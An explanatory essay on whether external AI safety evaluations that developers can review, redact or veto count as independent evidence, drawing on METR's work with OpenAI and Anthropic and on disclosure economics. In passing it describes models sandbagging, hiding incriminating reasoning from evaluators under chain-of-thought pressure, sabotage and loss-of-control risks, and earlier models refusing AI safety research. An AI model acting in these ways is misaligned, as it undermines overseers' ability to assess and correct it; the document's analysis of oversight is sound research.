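# Whether external AI evaluation reports reviewed by the developer count as independent evidence of safety

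## The reports and the dispute over them

An external AI evaluation is a test of an AI model by an organisation other than its developer, the company that built it, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. The evaluator may be a private firm, a government body such as the UK's AI Security Institute, or a nonprofit such as METR, which studies how well models act on their own. Most of this testing concerns severe risks, such as a model helping somebody make a biological weapon, breaking into computer networks or escaping its operators' control. The evaluator writes up its findings, and the developer often summarises them in the "system card" it publishes with a new model.

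Developers often read an evaluator's report before publication, under an agreement that lets them remove material or block the report. A report reviewed under such an agreement is a vetted report. People disagree about what readers can conclude when a vetted report finds no serious danger.

OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) divides the work behind these reports into three kinds: evaluations in which outsiders run their own tests, reviews of the developer's methods, and probing by subject experts, who try realistic scenarios and score how much the model helped. Outsiders who run tests produce new evidence, while those who review documents depend on what the developer wrote down. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, acknowledges that documents describe a safeguard's intended design but show little about how it performs under stress.

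### Why developers share secrets and then ask to read the draft

Outsiders can test some models without anyone's permission. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists fifteen model evaluation reports from March 2023 to September 2026. Three of them had no company involvement, and all three covered Chinese models whose weights anyone can download. An evaluator can test an unreleased model from a closed developer only if the developer grants access.

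Evaluators also need more than chat access to answer some questions. OpenAI has given evaluators access to early versions of its models, to versions with fewer safeguards, and to the raw chain of thought, which is the text a model produces while working through a problem. An evaluator who reads that text may catch a model underperforming on purpose, which might not be apparent from its final answers.

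Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives the developer's reasons for sharing confidential material with evaluators. Anthropic wants the public to be able to hold it to account, but some of the relevant information would help malicious actors, and some, such as details of training and computing power, is commercially sensitive. So it shows the material to evaluators and has them publish evidence and reasoned conclusions, which gives the public an informed judgement without revealing the material itself.

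A developer has reason to ask to see the draft, since an evaluator who has spent weeks with access to trade secrets may reveal one without noticing. OpenAI says it reviews and approves reports to protect confidentiality and ensure factual accuracy. METR (2026), in its report on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, called a check for sensitive intellectual property very reasonable.

But the contract language goes beyond that purpose. Excerpts that OpenAI published require the evaluator to get written approval before publishing anything, and "Confidential Information" covers the outputs of unreleased models and the evaluator's own work product. Read literally, this makes a finding about how an unreleased model behaves confidential even if it reveals no trade secret. Another excerpt loosens these terms by exempting academic publications of results from the publicly released version, and by ending the duty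 of secrecy after two years for everything except trade secrets.

### Commenting, redacting and blocking

"The developer reviewed the report" can describe three quite different powers.

A developer that can only comment suggests changes to the draft, and the evaluator decides which to accept. A right to redact lets the developer remove specified kinds of information, but the report is still published. A right of approval lets the developer block all or part of the report.

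Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* for METR, on terms that let Anthropic veto the review and redact any part of it. Anthropic also sent comments but redacted nothing. The reviewers made minor changes in response to the comments and changed none of their conclusions.

A right to redact is milder than a veto in that the public learns that an evaluation took place, but the developer can still remove most of what a reader would want. Anthropic could redact any non-public information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative for those conclusions, though METR had kept the right to tell readers about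 this.

A developer may also have a silent exit, an option to leave an evaluation before publication without the public finding out. For a company that uses it, a silent exit has much the same effect as a veto. METR offered one to the companies in the pilot behind its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. They could withdraw for any reason until they had approved non-public information for inclusion.

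These terms are changing quickly. In October 2026 Anthropic gave six METR staff access close to an employee's. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reported that the company could not veto their conclusions, but EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) noted that it could still require redactions of certain sensitive findings. The review by Jurkovic and colleagues came out five days after Anthropic announced this access, but it was done under the older terms. Two reports by the same evaluator about the same developer may therefore need to be read differently, even if they were published only weeks apart.

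### What "independent" covers

*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) defines independent evaluation as evaluation in which evaluators can use their own judgement about methods and interpretation, and communicate their findings, without undue influence from the developer or the infrastructure provider. Evaluators must also be able to run and repeat the tests, and to continue their work over time. An evaluator can meet some of these conditions but not others, so it helps to examine funding, access, choice of method, editorial control and publication separately for vetted reports.

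METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its assessments, although developers give it access and free use of their models. OpenAI offers to pay all its outside assessors, though some decline, and payment never depends on the result. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) focuses instead on the donors and careers that tie evaluators to the AI industry.

Those ties are hard to catch with a checklist. AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of evaluation organisations, asks whether evaluation staff work for the developer or its direct competitors at the same time. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, points out that one member of METR's October team was discussing a job with Anthropic during the assessment, and that METR could still correctly answer "no". Bak-Coleman takes this fact from METR's own disclosures,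 which counts somewhat in METR's favour, but the AEF-1 question would not have revealed it.

Access is harder to make independent, because the developer decides who gets it, how much they see and whether they can return. Bak-Coleman argues that AEF-1 cannot stop the prospect of future access from influencing present findings, because an evaluator may worry that the developer will not let it back after an unflattering report. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed OpenAI's November agreements with four assessors but judged them well short of the employee-level access that its chief executive, Sam Altman, had pledged in September.

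Adan and colleagues offer some evidence that control of resources matters even when the evaluator designs the tests. Among twelve African evaluation projects, none of those that had authority over design but not over infrastructure reached more than partial independence. This result applies only loosely to a well-funded American nonprofit, because it depends partly on how the researchers define independence and because many of the projects relied on funders and cloud providers.

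Whether an external evaluator chooses its own methods depends on the kind of job. An evaluator that runs its own test suite chooses them, while one that reviews the developer's safety argument starts from questions the developer framed.

Editorial control is the final say over a report's analysis, wording and conclusions. People easily confuse it with control over publication. An evaluator may have complete editorial control over a report that the developer then blocks, or the developer may guarantee publication but insist on rewriting the summary. A promise that "the evaluator's conclusions are its own" protects against rewriting but doesn't prevent the developer from blocking the report.

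### Evidence and certification

A finding is evidence for a claim if it is more likely to turn up when the claim is true than when it is false. It shifts a reader's belief, though perhaps only slightly. Certification is much stronger. A third party vouches for a product, and others rely on its word without further checks, as people do when they buy a kettle with a safety mark and don't inspect the wiring.

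Hardly anyone involved in external evaluations claims that they certify safety. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) describes them as additional evidence for claims about capabilities and safeguards. The Frontier Model Forum writes that they complement rather than replace a developer's internal processes. METR told readers of its GPT-5.6 Sol report not to treat it as robust formal oversight.

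In 2024, METR published *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role* to correct readers who had taken its 2023 evaluations for audits. It wrote that nobody should consider it to have "audited" OpenAI's GPT-4 or Anthropic's Claude. Those evaluations were informal pilots under non-disclosure agreements. METR had no right or duty to tell outsiders what it found, and there was no formal expectation that its findings would inform the release decision. It also lacked the access needed for a proper evaluation. Its staff could not fine-tune GPT-4 (train it further for particular tasks) and never saw the final version.

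Zach Stein-Perlman, who tracked AI companies' safety practices, made the critics' central point the same year. Stein-Perlman argued that external evaluation could improve a developer's own risk assessment, but would give the public accountability only if the evaluator could publish its results. The more basic complaint at the time was that evaluators had so little access to models before release. Stein-Perlman could find only one recent case of such access, when Google DeepMind shared a model with the UK institute.

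Both statements are now dated, the complaint about access more so than the condition about publication. By 2025 OpenAI was arranging outside tests of GPT-5 across several areas of risk, and by late 2026 METR had staff inside Anthropic.

A veto is also only one obstacle to certification. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that the science does not yet support talk of "verifying" and "auditing". Nobody has a settled method for measuring whether a powerful AI system might try to undermine human control, and developers do not make standardised claims that an auditor could clearly confirm or refute. If that is right, even an evaluator completely free to publish could not certify safety from loss of control, though it could still give much better evidence than one whose report the developer can stop.

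### Why buyers cannot judge safety for themselves

Economists sort goods by when a buyer can tell their quality. A buyer can judge a search good, such as a shirt of a certain colour, before paying, and an experience good, such as a restaurant meal, by using it. In 1973, Michael Darby and Edi Karni added credence goods, whose quality the buyer cannot judge even after use. For example, a driver whose car runs well after a repair still does not know whether the part the mechanic replaced was faulty.

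Uwe Dulleck and Rudolf Kerschbamer developed a general model of the idea in 2006, and *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty* (Erlei, 2025) runs experiments on a version of it. A buyer has either a big problem or a small one, both equally likely, and only the expert can tell which. The thorough treatment costs the expert 6 and cures either problem, while the cheap one costs 2 and cures only the small problem. A cure is worth 10 to the buyer.

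If nothing forces the expert to be honest, a self-interested one always provides the cheap treatment. Buyers expect this, and competition drives the price down to 3. They still buy, because a half chance of a cure at that price is better than staying out of the market, but everyone with a big problem pays for a treatment that cannot work. Human experts in Erlei's experiments behaved better than predicted. Requiring experts to solve the problem made the market more efficient, but letting buyers see which treatment they got did not.

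Safety from rare catastrophes is close to a credence good. Suppose one model has a 1-in-1,000 chance of causing a catastrophe in a year and another has a 1-in-100 chance. The first gets through the year safely 99.9% of the time and the second 99%. A user who sees no catastrophe that year learns almost nothing about which model they were using, even though the second is ten times as dangerous. Developers also tend to replace a model before a longer record can build up.

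A year without a catastrophe gives the public almost no evidence about whether an AI system is safe. Smaller incidents give some warning, and a catastrophe would settle the matter, but too late to help. Users cannot learn about this kind of safety from experience, as diners learn about a restaurant, which creates demand for a third party to certify what they cannot see. But a year without a catastrophe gives the public just as little evidence about whether the certifier did its job.

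### The critics' argument

The case against relying on vetted reports draws on Stein-Perlman's point about publication, Bak-Coleman's about future access, and the legal terms that METR itself has disclosed. In premises, it runs like this:

1. The public cannot observe for itself whether a model is safe from rare catastrophes.
2. An evaluator's private findings can inform the public only if the evaluator publishes them.
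3. The developer can block the report or remove parts of it.
4. The developer gains from reassuring reports and loses from alarming ones.
5. The evaluator has reasons to go along, because a contract binds it to secrecy and it wants access to the next model.
6. Readers cannot see what the developer held back, or what the evaluator decided not to write.
7. So readers could be looking at a reassuring report even if the model were unsafe.

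The conclusion is that nobody should rely on such a report without further checks, which is to say that it does not certify safety.

The argument does not depend on anyone lying. It would be enough for a legal team to read every draft with the company's interests in mind and for an evaluator to want to avoid a quarrel over one paragraph. The argument applies less where the developer can redact a report but not block it, because the third premise is then only partly true and readers at least know that there was a report.

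The conclusion depends on the word "could" in the last premise, which is enough for a conclusion about certification. To support the stronger claim that vetted reports are worthless, a critic would have to show that unsafe models yield reassuring reports about as often as safe ones do, and the seven premises don't establish that.

### The defenders' replies

One reply is that evaluators have reputations to protect. Forum AI's *How We Pick the Right Experts to Evaluate AI* argues that the public standing of the company's experts makes "quiet capture, pressure, or expedient compromise materially harder". Forum AI sells evaluations, so it has an interest in this claim, and it was comparing named experts with anonymous raters. The argument still applies to evaluators of frontier models, who may be less willing to go along with a misleading report if their reputations are at stake. It does much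 less to address the developer's veto. An honest evaluator whose report the developer blocks says nothing publicly, and its reputation doesn't suffer because nobody knows there was anything to report.

METR's defenders point to what it publishes about the review. When asked about the redactions to METR's GPT-5 report, Sato, who works at METR, listed the kinds of material removed and said that none of the redactions affected METR's conclusions or tone. Sato also thought the review was reasonable for a report that METR never meant as formal oversight. Such disclosure challenges the premise that readers cannot see what is missing, but only to the extent that the evaluator is free to describe what was removed and does so truthfully. It also cannot help with reports that are never published.

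The remaining reply is that an evaluator that put its name to a false account of its results would risk exposure through a leak, a departing employee or somebody else's tests of the released model, and readers might then discount everything it had ever published. Forum AI hints at this when it writes that its experts' "names are on the line". The risk deters false reporting most when a later test could contradict the report, as with a measured score on a set of software tasks. It is a much weaker deterrent when the report judges a catastrophe unlikely, since years could pass without any event that proved the judgement wrong.

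## What readers can infer from a report the developer could have blocked

How often unsafe models get reassuring reports depends on how the developer uses its power over the report, which an invented example can show.

Imagine 1,000 new models, of which 800 are safe to release and 200 are not. A reader who knows only this should give any one of them a 0.80 probability of being safe. An evaluator's test gives a reassuring result for 90% of the safe models and 30% of the unsafe ones, and assume for now that it doesn't rely on anything the developer tells the evaluator. If the evaluator tested all 1,000, the results would be:

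| | Reassuring result | Alarming result | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe models | 720 | 80 | 800 |
| Unsafe models | 60 | 140 | 200 |

If the evaluator publishes everything, 780 models get reassuring reports and 720 of those are safe, so a reassuring report raises the probability that a model is safe to 720/780 = 0.92. An alarming report lowers it to 80/220 = 0.36.

The likelihood ratio gives the same answers. A reassuring result is three times as probable for a safe model as for an unsafe one (0.9/0.3 = 3), so the reader's initial odds of 4 to 1 in favour of safety become 12 to 1, a probability of 12/13, or 0.92. For an alarming result the ratio is 0.1/0.7, or one seventh, and the odds fall to 4 to 7, a probability of 4/11, or 0.36. The ratio measures the strength of the evidence separately from the reader's starting point, so a more pessimistic reader who began at 0.50 would multiply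 by the same 3 and end at 0.75.

Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, proved that one observation is better news than another for every reader, whatever they believed beforehand, exactly when its likelihood ratio is higher. News is neutral if it is equally probable whatever the truth, so calling reassuring vetted reports worthless means claiming that they are equally probable whether or not the system is safe. Milgrom's example of good news is a period in which a system with an unknown failure rate does not fail. The year without a catastrophe in the earlier example is also good news, but only weakly, because its likelihood ratio is 0.999/0.99, or about 1.01.

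### When the developer blocks bad reports

Now suppose the developer blocks every alarming report and none of the reassuring ones. The reassuring reports keep their full value as evidence. Blocking removes only the 220 alarming reports, so the same 780 reassuring reports appear, 720 of them about safe models. A reader who sees one should still believe that the model is safe with probability 0.92.

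If readers know that an evaluation took place and no report appears, they can infer that the model is one of the 220 with an alarming result, so the probability that it is safe is 0.36. They would have reached the same probability by reading the blocked report, so blocking it doesn't make the developer look any safer. Readers do lose the report's details, such as what went wrong and how badly, which matter a good deal to anyone deciding how to respond.

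Grossman (1981) used boxes of apples to explain the general principle in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*. Buyers know that a box holds between 0 and 100 apples and that the seller has counted them. The seller may be vague or say nothing, but may not lie. If the seller promises "at least six apples", buyers should conclude that there are exactly six, since a seller with seven would have earned more by promising at least seven. If the seller says nothing, buyers should conclude that the box is empty. A seller who foresees this does best to state the true number.

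Economists call this unravelling. The seller with the fullest box discloses how full it is, the seller with the next fullest must then do the same to avoid being grouped with worse ones, and so on down to the empty box. Grossman focused on a seller with no competitors and no repeat customers, who has the most to gain from misleading people. Unravelling happens even then, because the pressure to disclose comes from what buyers infer from silence.

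Milgrom reached the same result for a salesman who holds several pieces of data and can conceal any of them but not misreport them. The buyer assumes the worst about whatever is missing, so the salesman discloses everything. Milgrom also pointed out that this relies on the strong assumption that the buyer can verify both the salesman's facts and the statement "I have reported everything I know".

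*Not Only What but also When* (Guttman, Kremer and Skrzypacz, 2011) lists the main conditions for unravelling. Everyone must know that the seller has the information, disclosing it must cost nothing, and buyers must be able to verify what the seller discloses. Vetted reports meet the verification condition fairly well if the evaluator publishes under its own name and nobody has altered the findings. They meet the cost condition less well, because a developer with trade secrets to protect can have an honest reason to hold back a favourable report.

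Suppose developers in the example also hold back a fifth of the reassuring reports to protect secrets, whether or not the model is safe. That adds 144 safe models and 12 unsafe ones to the silent group, which now has 224 safe models out of 376. If readers know an evaluation took place but see no report, the probability that the model is safe is now 0.60 rather than 0.36. Developers who withhold reports to protect real secrets therefore make silence less suspicious for all developers, including those with something to hide.

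### When readers don't know whether there was a test

The condition that everyone knows the seller has the information is often not met in AI evaluations. For instance, if a company had silently left METR's 2026 pilot, as the rules allowed, it would have looked to the public much like one that had never taken part.

Suppose evaluators test half of the 1,000 models, chosen at random, and readers don't know which half. The 500 untested models include 400 safe and 100 unsafe. Of the 500 tested, 110 get alarming results (40 safe and 70 unsafe), and the developers block all of those reports. Readers therefore see no report for 610 models, of which 440 are safe, so the probability that a model without a report is safe is 440/610, or about 0.72.

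A developer with an alarming result now gains a lot by blocking it, since publication would lower readers' confidence that the model is safe to 0.36. A developer with a reassuring result still does better to publish it, because readers' confidence would then be 0.92. Neither has a reason to act differently, so this pattern can last. Readers would have 0.80 confidence in an untested model if they knew that nobody had tested it, but they have slightly less because its developer can't easily prove that it isn't hiding a result.

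Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, similarly asked why company managers often withhold information such as earnings forecasts even though releasing it wouldn't harm the business. One answer is that investors can't tell whether a manager has any information. In the version of the model that Guttman and colleagues set out, managers without information can't prove that they have none, and managers with information disclose it only if it is better than what investors would assume from silence.

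Grossman's apple example shows how much sellers can hide this way. Suppose half the sellers haven't counted their apples and every number from 0 to 100 is equally likely. Sellers who have counted will then stay silent if they have fewer than about 41. Out of 1,000 sellers, the 500 who haven't counted have 50 apples on average, and about 207 have counted and found fewer than 41, with an average of about 21. The whole silent group averages about 41 apples, so sellers who have counted gain by staying silent only if they have fewer than that. If 90% of sellers have counted, the cut-off drops to about 24. It reaches zero (full unravelling) only when buyers are certain that every seller has counted.

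Jung and Kwon (1988), in *Disclosure when the Market is Unsure of Information Endowment of Managers*, developed the same idea and also explained how withheld information can come out later. If investors learn bad news from another source, a manager who has withheld mildly bad news may release it to show that things are not as bad as they fear. A developer might likewise release a withheld report after outsiders found a fault in a released model. Readers would then learn what was in the report and that the developer had withheld it.

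Publishing a list of which evaluations took place would therefore be useful even without the results. In the example, the list would split the 610 models with no published report into 500 untested models at 0.80 and 110 tested ones at 0.36. It would also make developers less willing to stay silent. Dye's later *Investor Sophistication and Voluntary Disclosures* (1998) found that the cut-off for disclosure falls steadily as investors become more likely to learn whether a firm has information.

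### Whether people distrust silence enough

Unravelling also requires readers to draw the right conclusion from silence. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, tested this with a laboratory game. A sender had private information and could disclose or withhold it, and a receiver then had to act. Senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information, although in theory they should have disclosed nearly everything.

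The researchers also asked the players what they believed, which helps to explain why. Senders' beliefs about how receivers would act were accurate on average and closely related to how much they withheld. Receivers also acted in line with their beliefs, but many were not suspicious enough about what silent senders were hiding. So the senders who stayed silent were mostly not making a mistake, because they correctly expected receivers to be too trusting.

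This changes the earlier conclusion that the developer gains nothing by blocking a report when everyone knows about the evaluation. Suppose half of readers ignore the silence and keep their belief at 0.80, while the other half correctly lower theirs to 0.36. The average belief is then 0.58, compared with 0.36 if the report were published, so the developer benefits from blocking it.

In a laboratory game, receivers were too trusting when they didn't get repeated feedback. People who read AI safety reports rarely get such feedback, since they seldom find out what a blocked report contained. But some of them are regulators, journalists or specialists who read these reports for a living, and they may be warier than the players in the game.

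### When bad findings turn into good ones

Unlike blocking, softening adds misleading reports to the reassuring ones. Suppose softening turns half of the alarming findings, for safe and unsafe models alike, into reassuring ones before publication. This adds 40 safe and 70 unsafe models to the 720 safe and 60 unsafe ones with honest reassuring reports. Of the 890 reassuring reports, 760 are now about safe models, a share of 0.85.

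The fall from 0.92 to 0.85 means that the chance that a model with a reassuring report is unsafe has almost doubled, from 8% to 15%. The likelihood ratio has dropped from 3 to 0.95/0.65, or about 1.5. If only a tenth of the alarming findings were softened, readers could still go up to 0.91. In this example, a reassuring vetted report would be worthless only if all the alarming findings were softened, which would leave readers at 0.80, where they started.

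Readers usually don't know how many bad findings the developer softens. A reader who thinks the developer is equally likely to soften half of them or none should average the probability of a reassuring report across the two cases. That probability is then 0.925 for a safe model and 0.475 for an unsafe one, a ratio of 1.95, so after seeing a reassuring report the reader should believe the model is safe with probability 0.89.

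An evaluator that expects the developer to veto its report may tone down the draft in the hope of getting something published. A right of approval can therefore soften a report as much as a right to rewrite it, even if the contract gives the evaluator full editorial control.

So far the test has stayed the same, but a developer that knows readers are suspicious might choose a different one. *Persuasion via Weak Institutions* (Lipnowski, Ravid and Shishkin, 2022) studies what happens when the sender can choose the test. In its example, a country's leader wants a firm to invest as much as possible and commissions a report on the economy from the central bank. The economy is equally likely to be good or bad. A large investment earns the firm 1 in a good economy and loses it 1 in a bad one. A small investment earns 3/4 or loses 1/4. The firm will invest heavily if it thinks the chance of a good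 economy is at least 3/4, and not at all if it thinks the chance is 1/4 or less.

If the bank always reports honestly, the leader's best plan is to commission a deliberately imprecise report, which is favourable three quarters of the time in a good economy and one quarter of the time in a bad one. After a favourable report, the firm puts the chance of a good economy at 3/4 and invests heavily. After an unfavourable one, it puts the chance at 1/4, is indifferent between a small investment and none, and makes the small one. The firm makes 1/4 on average, no more than it would have made without a report.

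Suppose the bank resists pressure only two thirds of the time, and otherwise releases whatever the leader wants. The firm no longer trusts a favourable blurry report enough to invest heavily, so the leader has to commission a report that would reveal the state of the economy if the leader didn't interfere. Out of six cases, three have a good economy and a favourable report, two have a bad economy and an honest unfavourable report, and one has a bad economy but a favourable report because the leader interfered. After a favourable report, the chance of a good economy is 3 in 4, just enough for the large investment. The firm now makes 1/3 on average, so it is better off with a less trustworthy bank.

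If the bank chose the fully revealing report itself and nobody interfered, the firm would make 1/2, so this isn't an argument for giving developers a veto. In this example, letting the leader design the report reduces the firm's payoff more than a one-in-three chance that the leader will tamper with a good one. This suggests that, for vetted reports, who chooses the test matters at least as much as who edits the write-up.

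If the bank resists pressure even slightly less than two thirds of the time, no report can persuade the firm to make the large investment, and the leader's average result drops abruptly from 4/3 to 1. A developer in a similar position would have a strong interest in keeping readers' trust high enough for reports to persuade them. But this argument assumes that readers know roughly how often interference happens, and readers of AI evaluations have little evidence about that.

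Customers may not benefit from a more revealing test. Hu and Lei (2023), in *Credibility in Credence Goods Markets*, applied a similar model to sellers such as doctors and mechanics, who diagnose a problem and also sell the cure. If monitoring is likely enough, the seller chooses a fully revealing test but manipulates an unfavourable result when nobody is watching. Customers still gain nothing overall because the seller sets prices that absorb the whole benefit, so more monitoring increases the seller's profit. How far this applies to AI depends on how much of the risk falls on paying customers, since the price of a model can't compensate people who never bought it.

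### When the developer can choose among evaluations

A developer can also get a misleading result from honest evaluators. Suppose it commissions three evaluations and publishes only the best. If each test independently has a 70% chance of being alarming for an unsafe model, all three are alarming with probability 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.343, so an unsafe model gets at least one reassuring result 65.7% of the time. A safe model gets at least one 99.9% of the time. Out of 1,000 models, 800 of them safe, about 799 safe models and 131 unsafe ones end up with a reassuring report. A model with a reassuring report therefore has a 799/930, or 86%, chance of being safe.

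That does about as much harm as softening half of the bad findings, even though no evaluator changed its report. The harm grows with more evaluations if the developer picks which results to publish. With ten, 97% of unsafe models would get at least one reassuring report, and readers would learn almost nothing from seeing it. Extra testing is very valuable if the developer publishes every result. If it published all three and all were reassuring, readers could raise their probability that the model is safe to 0.99.

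Readers can allow for this only if they know how many evaluations there were. Milgrom considered a buyer who has time to hear only a few of the salesman's facts. The salesman picks the most favourable ones, and the buyer assumes that the rest are no better than the weakest of those. The buyer can infer this because he knows how many facts the salesman has. A reader who doesn't know about the other two evaluations would take the published report at face value and accept 0.92.

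Arieli and Stewart (2025), in *Bayesian Persuasion without Commitment*, modelled a sender who gathers evidence in private and then decides what to disclose, while the receiver doesn't know how many experiments the sender could run. Although the sender's ability to hide experiments gives the receiver more reason for suspicion, under general conditions the sender can do just as well as one who had committed in advance to the most persuasive way of testing and reporting.

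The best-known example of choosing the most favourable evaluator comes from finance, where banks could see several credit ratings before deciding which to use. *Ratings Shopping and Asset Complexity* (Skreta and Veldkamp, 2008) quotes a former chief of the rating agency Moody's, who described banks that paid only for the rating they wanted and could otherwise try a competitor. In the model that Skreta and Veldkamp published in 2009, sellers see several ratings and disclose only the most favourable, so the disclosed ratings are too high on average even though each agency's estimate is unbiased.

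They also tried to explain why inflated ratings had appeared only recently, even though sellers had been paying for ratings since the 1970s. They argued that the assets had become more complicated. Raters mostly agree about simple assets, so sellers gain little by shopping around, but raters differ more about complicated ones, which gives sellers a reason to look for the highest rating.

The same goes for the invented AI test, where the figure of 0.86 assumes that the three evaluators make their mistakes independently. If they all used the same method and made the same mistakes, choosing among them would gain the developer nothing, and a reassuring report would still raise readers' belief to 0.92. The choice would also matter little if the tests were very accurate. With a test that was right 99% of the time, picking the most reassuring of three reports would lower readers' belief only from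 0.997 to 0.993. Tests for loss of control are far less accurate than that, and evaluators have plenty of room to disagree because, as Cotra points out, the field has no settled method.

Skreta and Veldkamp argue that more competition among rating agencies would worsen the bias, because sellers would have more ratings to choose from. Having investors commission the ratings reduces the bias, but it could cause the market for information to collapse. So adding AI evaluators won't by itself make published reports more reliable. Their reliability depends on whether a developer can drop one evaluator's findings and publish another's.

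### Why bad news that survives review is strong evidence

Developers have obvious reasons to remove an alarming finding and hardly ever a reason to add one. Readers therefore have to ask whether a reassuring sentence was more alarming before the developer's review, but they have much less reason to suspect that the review made an alarming sentence worse.

In the earlier example where half of the alarming findings become reassuring before publication, 40 alarming reports about safe models and 70 about unsafe ones remain. The probability that a model is safe given an alarming report is therefore 40/110 = 0.36, the same as when the evaluator published everything. The review has cut the likelihood ratio of a reassuring report from 3 to about 1.5, but an alarming report is still seven times as probable for an unsafe model as for a safe one. If the developer also persuaded the evaluator to tone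 down the remaining alarming findings, the originals were worse, and readers should be more worried than the published wording suggests.

This reasoning can fail if the developer is selective about which bad findings it lets through. It may have evidence that an alarm is false and willingly publish the alarm with a rebuttal. Suppose it lets through three quarters of the false alarms but only a quarter of the true ones. Readers then see 60 alarming reports about safe models and 35 about unsafe ones, so the probability that a model with an alarming report is safe is 0.63. That is still below the 0.80 they began with, but well above 0.36. A developer may also allow a few small criticisms because they make the rest of the report look candid. A published criticism is therefore most informative when the developer had strong reason to block it, for example because it could delay a release or bring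 in a regulator.

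## What developers' reviews have changed in practice

Nobody has measured how often developers block or soften bad findings. METR provides the closest thing to a record, since it usually publishes the terms of a developer's review and some account of what the review changed.

An evaluation report can change at several stages before publication. The evaluator first decides what to include. The developer's researchers then correct mistakes and offer further evidence, which may persuade the evaluator to drop a criticism, or they fix the problem so that the criticism no longer applies. Legal and communications staff check for anything the company wants to keep secret. METR has disclosed more about the legal check than about the other stages, but in its work with Anthropic, the exchanges between researchers led to far more changes.

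### What OpenAI's reviews removed in 2025

METR published its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5 on August 7, 2025, after OpenAI reviewed the text. According to Sato, METR removed further details and exact wording from an "assurance checklist", some of the longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and some context about an interim report it had given OpenAI on August 1.

The most important of these is the checklist, which asks the developer to confirm things that an evaluator needs to be true but can't test. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) reproduces a similar list. One item was that nobody had trained the model in a way that would quietly reduce a relevant ability, and another was that the company knew of no other information essential to judging what the model could do. METR wrote in its *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) that OpenAI's answers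 had made it more confident that its GPT-5 results weren't misleading. So some of the redacted detail concerned evidence that METR had relied on. Sato may well be right that the redactions didn't affect METR's conclusions, but readers lost a way to check those conclusions.

In its answers to its own checklist, Anthropic first said that it had put negligible training pressure on the model's chain of thought. Such pressure can teach a model to leave incriminating thoughts out of the text that evaluators read. When METR asked for more detail, Anthropic looked again, found evidence that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. METR also tried to check the answers by interviewing employees who hadn't seen them, but it had completed only one interview by the time it published. That interview revealed no substantial inconsistencies. METR published the questions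 but couldn't publish Anthropic's answers.

METR again needed OpenAI's approval in October 2025, for its account of work on gpt-oss-120b, a model whose weights anyone can download. Before releasing the model, OpenAI retrained it to see how dangerous a malicious user could make it, and METR reviewed the method. OpenAI wanted only recommendations that it could carry out within 14 business days. METR made 17, including that OpenAI should give clear criteria for classing a model as "High" capability, a danger threshold in its safety policy.

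METR disclosed one material edit to this account. Its draft explained how OpenAI had responded to the request for criteria, and mentioned differences between OpenAI's published paper and an earlier version. OpenAI asked METR to remove this because it considers the contents of unreleased drafts confidential. As METR describes it, OpenAI was applying a general rule about drafts rather than protecting a particular trade secret, but the edit removed evidence about METR's main remaining criticism.

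OpenAI could have blocked METR's post, but it let the post appear with both its criticism and a lower score than OpenAI had given itself. METR reported that OpenAI had published no clear criteria. When METR raised the matter again, OpenAI replied that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biological and chemical risks, but it didn't share the thresholds, the reasoning behind them or how it had registered them. OpenAI's model card said that it had adopted 9 of the 17 recommendations. METR credited it with 8, apparently because METR judged that OpenAI had only partly met the request for criteria.

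### Criticisms that went away because Anthropic answered them

Anthropic writes risk reports arguing that its models are unlikely to cause particular kinds of catastrophe, and METR reviews some of them. METR's October 2025 review covered sabotage, meaning harmful actions that a model takes on its own initiative. Anthropic reviewed METR's text for publication and changed nothing. But an earlier version of the text had raised 17 minor and 6 significant issues, and the published version raised 9 minor and 3 significant ones. Some of those 12 issues were new, so more than 11 of the original 23 no longer appeared.

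METR explained that Anthropic had addressed many of the issues by revising its report. If the revisions were sound, the evaluation served its purpose and the public got a better risk report. But readers had only the totals, so they couldn't tell which criticisms Anthropic had addressed and which METR had dropped.

METR's next review made this much easier to see. In March 2026, METR (2026) published two reviews of Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6, one of the version it first received in February and one of the version Anthropic revised in response. It advised readers to use the first. An appendix listed the criticisms METR had dropped between the two, including two significant and six minor ones. One significant criticism was that Anthropic's argument assumed dangerous goals would come mainly from reinforcement learning (training by reward), when they could also arise at other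 stages of training.

Some criticisms were dropped for reasons readers can't check. For instance, METR had wanted more analysis of why Opus 4.6 refused to help with AI safety research less often than earlier models. Anthropic explained the cause privately, and METR withdrew the point. The review records the withdrawal but not the explanation, so readers have to trust METR's judgement that the explanation was good.

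By comparison, the formal publication review changed very little. METR reworded its description of one minor issue to reveal less about how the scale and training of Opus 4.6 differed from those of its predecessor, and wrote that none of its major conclusions depended on what it had removed.

### A harsh review that Anthropic could have vetoed

METR was more critical in May 2026, when it reviewed Anthropic's case that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. Anthropic relied mainly on a survey that asked 16 employees whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. The most sceptical answer available was "unlikely", defined as a less than 50% chance. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) pointed out that this answer could imply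 a true level of risk anywhere from 0% to 50%.

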